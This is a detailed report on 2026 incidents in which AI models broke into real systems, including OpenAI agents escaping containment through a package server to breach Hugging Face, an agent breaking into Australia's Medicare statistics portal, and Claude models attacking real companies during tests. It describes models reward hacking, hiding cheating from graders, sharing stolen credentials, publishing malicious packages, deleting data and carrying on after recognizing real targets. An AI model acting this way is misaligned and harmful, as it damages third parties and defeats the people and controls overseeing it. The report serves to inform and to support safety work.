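# Unauthorized access to real computer systems by AI models in 2026: the admissions of Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI around the Medicare breach

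## What happened, in what order, and the terms needed to follow it

In 2026 four AI companies acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without the owners' permission. On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test network and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases involving the company's Claude models, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. Meta acknowledged one case in early August. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. A few days later the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's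 public health insurance scheme.

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests that the security company Irregular had built or was running, and the stated cause of each was a setup error that left the test machines connected to the internet. OpenAI's models had no such connection when they targeted Hugging Face, so they made one by exploiting a software flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Anthropic drew this contrast itself on 30 July, calling its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* made the same comparison that day, and Axios later corrected the story to make clear that, by Anthropic's account, Claude had not "escaped".

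Two later disclosures made the contrast less clear. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported a case of its own from an Irregular test, caused by the same setup error, so OpenAI appears on both sides of the contrast. In September, Anthropic revised its explanation to attribute its cases to misalignment, meaning model conduct that departs from what its developers intend, as well as to the setup error.

### How a security evaluation works

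Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how well it can attack computers to help decide what protections it needs. Anthropic has done this since February 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises. Testers run these exercises on an agent, which is a language model with tools, typically a computer's command line. The model writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought), issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command, without a person intervening between steps.

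Suppose the exercise concerns an invented delivery firm. The testers set up three machines on a private network. The agent works from the first, the second runs the firm's website, and the third holds its customer database. The testers put a line of random characters, called the flag, in the database. In the prompt, they tell the agent that this is a simulation, name the firm, and instruct the agent to find the flag. The agent probes the website, finds a form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, uses the form to extract a password, logs in and copies out the flag. A program compares the characters with the right answer and records a success.

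Security specialists call this a capture-the-flag exercise, and people train on such exercises too. The tester prescribes no method, since part of the purpose is to see what the agent comes up with. Testers also try to make the surroundings lifelike, so an agent can't tell from a realistic company website alone that it has left the exercise. Anthropic relied on this point in July when it explained why Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise.

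An evaluation run is one attempt at one exercise, from start to finish, and its transcript is the stored record of the reasoning, commands and results. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company's first search for problems, in July, covered 141,006 runs, of which only six belonged to the incidents it reported at the time.

The scope of an exercise is the set of systems that an agent may attack. In the delivery-firm example, the scope is the private network, and a careful prompt would list its addresses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, set a scope in an exercise that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The institute also deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could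 download tools as a human attacker would, but it did not specify how they could use that access. In its four cases, Anthropic set no scope in its prompts. It told Claude that it had no internet access and did not limit where it could look for the flag. Anthropic has since said that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

A tester can only authorize attacks on machines whose owners have agreed. If the agent gets into somebody else's server, the access is unauthorized, regardless of what the prompt allowed or what the model believed the server to be. The model's belief is still relevant to blame.

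These tests also run with some of the usual protections off. A publicly released model is trained to refuse dangerous requests and usually runs alongside classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of misuse and block it. A refusal during a test would hide what the model can do, so testers who want to measure raw ability remove some of these protections. Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the model's safety training. It wrote that this practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed the classifiers and also used models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

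Containment means the technical barriers that keep an agent inside its test environment, the computers and network set up for the evaluation. The simplest barrier is to have no connection to the outside, but that is often impractical because agents need to install software while they work. OpenAI's environment allowed one narrow route for this purpose, an internal server that fetched software packages from public collections for the agents. The models found a zero-day vulnerability (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it) in that server's software, and from there they moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access.

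The agents in the Irregular tests had nothing of the kind to defeat. The companies say the problem was a misconfiguration, meaning that a setup error gave the environment internet access it was not supposed to have. In the delivery firm example, the agent tries the firm's website and for some reason cannot reach the simulated copy. It then tries the name on the internet, reaches a real delivery firm that happens to have the same name, and starts attacking it. Name clashes like this occurred in one of Anthropic's cases and in OpenAI's Irregular case. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they also occurred at Google.

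"Misconfiguration" may be too simple a word, though. Anthropic also wrote of a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner, and a source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. Two companies having different ideas of whether the network should be open is a different kind of mistake from a wrong network setting, and better engineering alone would not prevent it.

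The Medicare case does not fit the pattern because it did not arise from a security test. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that OpenAI's research team had set an agent to use the internet to research public medicine spending. The agent already had internet access for this task, so it did not need to break containment to reach the portal. The barriers it bypassed were on the Australian side. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, describes an agent that bypassed repeated access blocks.

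"Getting past barriers" can mean escaping a test environment or breaking into someone else's system. At Hugging Face, the models did both, getting through OpenAI's containment and then their target's defences. The Medicare agent did only the second, as did Claude, which used weak passwords and other basic techniques to get into systems it had reached over an open connection. Hugging Face therefore stands apart as the only case of escape from a test environment, but the companies look much more alike when the comparison is about entering other people's systems.

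### The order of events

Anthropic, Meta and Google all made their admissions after the Medicare breach but before anyone outside the companies and the Australian government was likely to know of it, so the admissions were not a response to it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the intrusion at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is why both dates are in circulation. The public heard of the breach three months later. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared shortly after 7 a.m. on 24 September in Australia, which was late afternoon on 23 September in New York.

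The sequence began on 16 July when, according to the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had breached some of its systems and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI identified the model on 21 July. In response, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day. It had found three incidents by 24 July and published its findings on 30 July.

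Irregular, meanwhile, notified its customer OpenAI on 29 July, and a spokesperson later told Sabin that all the "relevant labs" had heard by the end of that month. OpenAI published its admission on 4 August, in the post that also covered the British tests. Meta's admission was public by 6 August, when *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) quoted a company spokesperson who promised a full retrospective. On 11 August, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on the common supplier. Google did not confirm its case until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story.

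Anthropic's fourth case became public in between, on 9 September according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company had missed it in July and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The British tests had also involved Claude. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during those tests.

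| Company and model | Date of intrusion | Disclosure | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, at Hugging Face | Before 16 July 2026 | 21 July, post by OpenAI | Models exploited a zero-day to get online and cheat on a test |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, at three organizations | From April 2026 | 30 July, post by Anthropic | Misconfiguration; from September also misaligned conduct |
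| OpenAI: unnamed model, at a real website during an Irregular test | Not given | 4 August, post by OpenAI | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5, using outside accounts and services during UK AISI tests | 25–28 July 2026 | 4 August, posts by UK AISI and OpenAI | Internet access left on deliberately, with no clear rules for its use |
| Meta: unnamed model, at a third-party service during an Irregular test | Not given | By 6 August, statement to the press, in Maundrill | Misconfiguration by Irregular |
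| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6, at third-party systems | January 2026 | 9 September, assessment by Anthropic | Misconfiguration; model's conduct still under study |
| Google: Gemini, at three companies during an Irregular test | May 2026 | 18 September, confirmation after a newspaper report, in Sabin | Internet left open by mistake, according to Irregular |
| OpenAI: internal agent, at the Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | 23 September (24 September in Australia), announcement by the prime minister, in SBS News | OpenAI found it in a review of "misaligned model activity" |

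The intrusions were not disclosed in the order they happened. The earliest known case is Claude's, in January. Gemini's three break-ins in May also came before the Medicare breach, and the Hugging Face intrusion, the first to become public, was among the later ones. Outsiders could not have known this in July. When Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI, the OpenAI intrusion that the public knew in any detail was the one at Hugging Face, the most technically elaborate of them all. Two days earlier, OpenAI had added to its post that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more during other evaluations. OpenAI's Irregular case, which looks very like one of Anthropic's, became public five days after Anthropic's post. The Medicare case became public seven weeks after that, although OpenAI's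 security team had a written record of it by 12 August.

OpenAI has also acknowledged other kinds of conduct. On 5 September it admitted that it had not disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the days after the Medicare announcement, news emerged that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had tried to hack other sites, including some of the US government's. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

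*Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September (Mills, 2026), cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The figure includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, so it cannot be used as a count of break-ins. Most of the incidents so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. Each company had done hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misconduct would produce a large total.

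## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the Medicare statistics portal

The comparison with OpenAI rests mainly on two intrusions by its agents, about three weeks apart. In June, an agent researching medical spending for the company broke into an Australian government server. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke out of OpenAI's network and into Hugging Face. OpenAI holds the records of what its agents did in both cases, so much of the evidence is its own account. But Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from its side, and in November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach.

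### How the agents got out, and what they were looking for

The test in July was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a software flaw and write working code to exploit it. Its creators have said that some of its 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, despite many attempts.

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release and had trained to persist at long tasks and cooperate with other agents. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to customers. It accounted for less of the activity, but GPT-5.6 agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's production systems, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

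The package server the agents used to get out was Artifactory, made by JFrog. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its test environment tried to go online. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got around them through Artifactory.

The barrier had failed before, though. By 26 May, agents in training runs had used a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline on 5 July, tightened its restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI now concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The models did have to break its containment, but when the tests resumed, its security staff already knew of an administrator-level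 break-in on the server that the containment depended on.

The attacks on OpenAI's own systems continued after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI wrote in its July post that the models inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and searched for a way in. Mistaken identity, which occurred in some of the Irregular tests, is unlikely here because the agents targeted the real company for what they thought it stored.

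The unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of this. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another on the Artifactory server, where they shared tools and stolen passwords and access keys. According to the technical report, 93% of the tasks mentioned in the notes came from the 198 that no model had solved, which make up only 22% of the test. OpenAI also found that the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join in.

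OpenAI classes the conduct as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as its designers intended. The company traced the behavior to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and submitted a copy, which the training process rewarded. Such cheating became more common over the training runs leading up to the incident. The models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and were explicit about this in their chains of thought. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

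OpenAI describes the incident overall as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and the notes. The impossible tasks are a fault in the test, so OpenAI itself attributes the behavior partly to the setup. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. If that result holds up, the software and instructions greatly affected whether the models attacked. Anthropic has said something similar about Claude and the missing statement of scope.

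### What the agents reached at Hugging Face and Modal

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first account of the damage on 16 July. The company had found unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

OpenAI later described much wider access. It said the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also altered one private code repository, but the change did not reach the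 live service.

The data the agents copied fits the motive. According to the July post, they got test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. According to the technical report, they also copied two private files belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark: a 16-megabyte archive and a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. But the access they collected went far beyond the files they were looking for. It included a company's messaging credentials, which have no obvious use for an agent that needs only test solutions.

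The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the best documented of all, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI had records of it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the excerpt from its technical report in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. When OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about credentials it had found among its agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Both investigations had also found the same account on a third company's service. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the attack "very sophisticated" after reading Hugging Face's technical account.

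Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His judgement is about the company and leaves open how to describe the conduct of the models, which deliberately looked for a way into systems they had no permission to enter.

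The agents also used a Modal customer's container as a base for the attack. Modal is a cloud company whose customers run programs in containers, which are sealed-off compartments on shared machines. The customer was hosting a CyberGym application that anyone could reach without logging in. An agent exploited the application, took full control of the container and used it to relay traffic and to run code inside Hugging Face's systems. An agent working from there also downloaded the 731-megabyte file.

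Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform or the isolation between customers, so the victim was Modal's customer. The lack of a login matters little, because people may use an open application for its intended purpose, and OpenAI describes what the agent did as exploitation. Agents also stored credentials and attack files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Someone had left that account's credentials exposed online.

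### What the agent did at Medicare

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes figures on medical benefits, medicines, immunisation and organ donation. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the site's reporting tool takes requests without a login. The agent therefore did not need permission to visit it.

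In a September statement, OpenAI described the agent's run as an internal evaluation in which its models were trying to find answers about Australia. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), a report from the news agency AAP, calls it a training exercise. The difference could matter because a model that succeeds by a forbidden method in training may be rewarded and so become more likely to do it again, as OpenAI found with the models at Hugging Face.

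On either description, nobody had asked the Medicare agent to hack anything. It had a desk research task and resorted to breaking in. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were working on ExploitGym, where attacking software is the assignment, and they went wrong by cheating and by choosing the wrong target. The Medicare case did far less damage, but it is arguably more worrying as evidence of how a model behaves when it cannot complete a task by legitimate means.

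According to the timeline in Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that compiles health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent ran without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September gives the most detailed description of what the agent did on the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent then read parts of the site's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also managed to "create and read back a small test file on the server". OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient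 records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or set up a way to return.

A small test file does little harm, but it shows that the agent could change the server as well as read from it. OpenAI's public statement two weeks later disclosed less than the email, mentioning aggregate health statistics and internal file names but not writing. When Albanese said on 24 September that the agent had also written files to an internal server, Novaknown treated this as the least supported part of the story because OpenAI's published account did not back it up. The email, which reporters later obtained, shows that Albanese was right on this point and that OpenAI had already told Services Australia about it.

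On 15 September, the cybersecurity team at Services Australia confirmed that the vulnerability existed, which supports OpenAI's account of how the agent got in but does not establish which files it read. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The assurance about patient records therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own logs. Albanese did describe the site's contents as non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending, which offers some independent reassurance.

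On 24 September, Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that the hacking had potentially compromised three other Australian government systems besides Medicare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, including the Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, counts six government sites that had received a notice from the company. The sixth belonged to the state of New South Wales, where in June agents had accessed historical non-public data on bushfires.

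These counts do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI says it notifies an organization even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public, and that a notice does not mean an agent compromised the recipient's system. The six notices therefore cannot be counted as six break-ins like the Medicare one. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no Australian cases beyond those already public, though it was still reviewing past agent activity.

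### Whether the Medicare agent broke containment

Novaknown compares the two cases, arguing that a system working on a research task may go beyond the boundary its operator intended. The comparison is fair but limited, because OpenAI has not described any escape from its own containment in the Medicare case.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes the apology Kwon read to the committee, in which Kwon said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Kwon was apologising for what the agents did on those sites, and did not suggest that they should have been offline. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training at once if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed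 to. That sounds like supervision of agents that are given internet access, although the wording would also cover agents that gain access by escaping.

Coker's report that the agent was assigned to use the internet is stronger evidence. If it is right, OpenAI gave the agent the connection. But according to the technical report on Hugging Face, OpenAI's research systems allowed only some training and test runs to reach the web, through a controlled service. Since late May, agents had also been able to get out through the flaw in Artifactory, and OpenAI did not block the vulnerable routes until early July. Both ways of getting online therefore seem to have existed on 18 June, and OpenAI does not appear to have said which one the Medicare agent used, though it was probably the controlled service.

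The same report describes a smaller case, in which an agent misused web access that OpenAI had given it. On 13 May, during a training run, the agent could not find a file it needed. It reasoned that the exercise might have originated on Hugging Face, so it went there and tried to obtain the file with someone else's access token, which was already exposed online.

On the evidence so far, the Medicare agent did much the same on a larger scale, so in terms of containment the case is closer to Claude's intrusions than to the one at Hugging Face. But two differences from Claude's cases count against OpenAI. The company presumably opened the connection on purpose, so it can't blame a network error. And the agent had been asked for real facts about a real country, so the task involved no simulated target that the portal could have been mistaken for.

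The two incidents also differed in technical difficulty. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", whereas OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Preventing a repeat of Hugging Face requires networks that very capable agents cannot break. Stronger networks would not have prevented the Medicare breach if OpenAI meant the agent to be online. Preventing that kind of breach requires better conduct by the model, better instructions, or monitoring that stops it in time.

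### Albanese's criticism and OpenAI's reply

Albanese announced the breach while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express what he called Australia's "extreme concern". SBS News reported that he said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public about security flaws.

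OpenAI did not contest this. On 29 September it published an apology, said it should have handled its response better, and promised an Australian task force to help protect against future attacks. By then Albanese was describing the company as "constructive and open". A week later Kwon flew in from the United States to apologise in person. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) notes that Altman had declined to appear.

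Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed speaking to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said staff had used the email address because they thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Kwon accepted that going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate.

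These answers explain the notification better than the intrusion. Kwon called the breach accidental. That is accurate about OpenAI's intentions, but the agent broke into one agency's server after failing to get non-public data from another, which is not an accident in the ordinary sense. Kwon also advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites. When a committee member asked whether an OpenAI model could breach water, gas or oil facilities, he said the company did not know, because it would depend on each operator's safeguards. He may well be right, but his answer means that OpenAI itself could not offer assurance that its models would leave such systems alone.

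### The Australian inquiries

The government responded with a forensic investigation of Services Australia's systems, partly to find out what other government systems the agents had affected. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with the investigation. The government also set up a rapid response taskforce on the breach and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) describes a separate rapid review of how well existing AI governance and laws deal with hacks of this kind. Departments have also had to assess their ageing technology.

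No findings from the taskforce or the rapid review appear to be public yet, so the most substantial official record is the correspondence that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. It contains more about how the government handled the news than about the agent. For example, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. The papers also confirm that nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the point at which the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials had all heard about the breach.

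An Australian Senate inquiry separately summoned Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as The News International's *Australia summons OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs after rogue AI agent breach* (2026) reported. Both companies declined to send executives to its hearing on 1 October, citing the short notice, and the hearing did not go ahead. The joint select committee on AI heard from Kwon on 6 October. Its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

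Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified to the same committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case in which Claude had interacted with Australian government systems without authorization. This is a meaningful but narrow difference between the companies, because it concerns only one country's government and Anthropic had by then acknowledged break-ins elsewhere. Orr could not say whether customers had used Claude against Australian systems, because Anthropic does not retain customer data under some arrangements.

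Both companies told the committee that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. The government is considering one, and Labor plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. The government has also said that it will pursue criminal charges if possible, but at the end of September it had not yet determined who was legally responsible for the agent's actions. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, told an industry event that AI companies calling for more regulation may not realise how far existing rules, including those on cybersecurity, already apply to them.

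## Anthropic's account of four incidents with Claude

Anthropic has given two accounts of break-ins by Claude. Its July report covered three incidents. Its September account described those three in much more detail, added a fourth from January, and was more critical of Claude. In all four, a single instance of Claude worked alone on an exercise built by Irregular. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation and, wrongly, that it had no internet access. The prompt did not define the exercise's scope.

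### The company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into an invented company's chat application and find the name of one of its users, which was the flag. In four runs of this exercise, it attacked the same real company. In the run with the most aggressive actions, which Anthropic examined most closely, Claude spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that might belong to the invented company and came across a real one with a nearly identical name, whose web application was live on the internet.

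Within a few actions, Claude wrote in its chain of thought that this was a real website. Later it counted 433 users and called them real. It carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, since the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise network. It almost never asked whether anyone had authorized the attack. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user account. The attack ended only when the company's server stopped responding.

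The July description was milder. Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three incidents, but wrote only that Claude had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It did not mention the bulk download of email addresses or the deletion. It reported that all four runs had eventually recognized the company as real and that none had stopped for that reason. It also wrote that Claude had difficulty reaching its simulated target, which makes it sound as if the exercise was broken. But in the run that Anthropic later studied in depth, Claude had attacked that target for most of the session without finding the flag.

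According to *Addressing Recent Incidents* by Irregular, the company that built the exercise, the instructions included both the target's name and the internal network addresses where the model should find it. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the prompt set no limits on where to look, because a prompt can list addresses without forbidding the model to go elsewhere. But Claude had been given the intended target's location, and the real company's website was not at those addresses. Irregular still believes that the models mistook the real site for part of the challenge.

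### The package that ran on 15 systems

Claude Mythos 5 was working on a different invented company. A document in the exercise indicated that someone at the company would install a particular package from PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, but no package of that name existed. Claude decided to publish one containing malicious code and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but finds it plausible.

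Claude could reach the real PyPI and spent most of the session getting an account there. It needed an email address for the account and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

Claude then published three versions of the package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and Claude used them to get into that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Claude then began preparing another malicious package and was still working on it when the session timed out. The July report did not mention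 this.

Claude had considered early on that all this might be real. At action 81, before it had an account, it noticed that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. It wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". In the same train of thought, it decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said in July that Claude had reached this conclusion partly because it did not recognize the certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for a website's identity, although they were genuine. Claude also took the systems' 2026 date, which was correct, as proof that someone had staged the environment.

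After that, Claude never tested the question systematically. When the vendors' scanners began installing the package, Claude took them for scripted characters in the exercise. Anthropic wrote in July that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths Claude went to, that this was no longer just an exercise. That seems right, since the designer of a self-contained puzzle would be unlikely to expect the player to look for money to rent a phone number.

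### The target that shut down

The third model was an internal, general-purpose research model that Anthropic considered about as capable as Mythos 5. It reached its assigned targets through a gateway and at first worked on them as intended. But the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, before the model had finished the task. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet.

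Unlike Mythos 5, it then made a serious effort to find out where it was. According to Anthropic, it ran tests and reasoned about the results for roughly 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Websites presented genuine security certificates, but some replies came back faster than seemed possible over a real connection. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

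That conclusion made the attack easier to justify. The model scanned the addresses around its old target and wrongly decided that the machines there, which belonged to unrelated organizations, were targets for other competitors in the same exercise. In July, Anthropic said the model had scanned roughly 9,000 addresses or machines. The model used passwords and access tokens to get into one organization's system, downloaded files and left behind a script for controlling the system remotely. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

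The extent of the break-in is slightly unclear. In September, Anthropic wrote that the model had broken into several neighboring systems, but corrected this the next day to say that it had tried several and got into one. A timeline in the corrected report still describes the model breaking into "neighboring hosts and their cloud accounts". The July report, like the correction, describes a break-in at one company.

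In July, Anthropic emphasized that this model stopped, listing it among the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. It wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but cautioned that three isolated incidents could not settle the question. By September the pattern had largely disappeared. Anthropic's experiments suggested that the model may have stopped by luck, and the company was now most worried about Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7.

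### The target that Claude broke

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target by assigning it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It determined that the task was now impossible and issued a command to abort. The command failed because of a setup error, which Anthropic says was in its own evaluation software. Claude tried to give up seven more times during the run.

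Between those attempts, Claude kept looking for the flag. It tried other permitted routes to the target, then explored its surroundings and found a way onto the internet. It got into a third party's machine, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when Claude used up its token allowance.

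This model mostly described the machines as part of the exercise, though it never claimed to be in a simulated internet. It never addressed whether it had permission to enter the machines. At one point it raised the possibility that they were "random cloud instances" unrelated to its challenge, but a few hundred actions later it concluded that they probably belonged to the exercise because they had all started at the same time.

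Anthropic is less concerned about this case than the others, mainly because Claude tried to quit. The setup was also more at fault here than in the other cases. The environment was open when it should have been closed, and the abort command, the one action that would have ended the run safely, had no effect. Even so, Claude could have stopped acting and explained why instead of breaking into someone's server. Anthropic has studied this incident only briefly, so its judgment is preliminary.

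### How open the path was

One contrast Anthropic drew with OpenAI in July was that the Claude models had "accessed the internet via an open path". This describes Opus 4.7 well, since the compartment it was working in had an unintended direct internet connection.

The other models took longer routes to the internet. By action 30, Mythos 5 had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet, and Anthropic now writes that the model "quickly exited its intended environment". The internal research model got online by routing its traffic through the machines it had been told to attack, which should not have been online. The early version of Opus 4.6 got online the same way.

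Neither report suggests that Claude exploited a flaw in the containment itself. These exercises ask models to use credentials and move from one machine to the next, so a model could reach the internet this way without trying to escape. Anthropic had hinted at the longer routes in July, when it said the setup error was in machines that Claude "accessed as part of the evaluation". The phrase "an open path" is therefore defensible, but it suggests that Claude started with a working connection. In three of the four incidents, Claude had to find one after being told in the prompt that none existed. The incidents still differ from the Hugging Face case, because no Claude model had to get past a network control that blocked it.

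### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic explained in July that the prompt had said there was no internet access, so Claude believed everything it found was part of the simulation, where its job was to attack things. Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable, but conceded that the line between an operational failure and an alignment failure was not perfectly sharp. Reports tended to leave out this qualification. For example, KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic had labelled the incidents an "operational failure".

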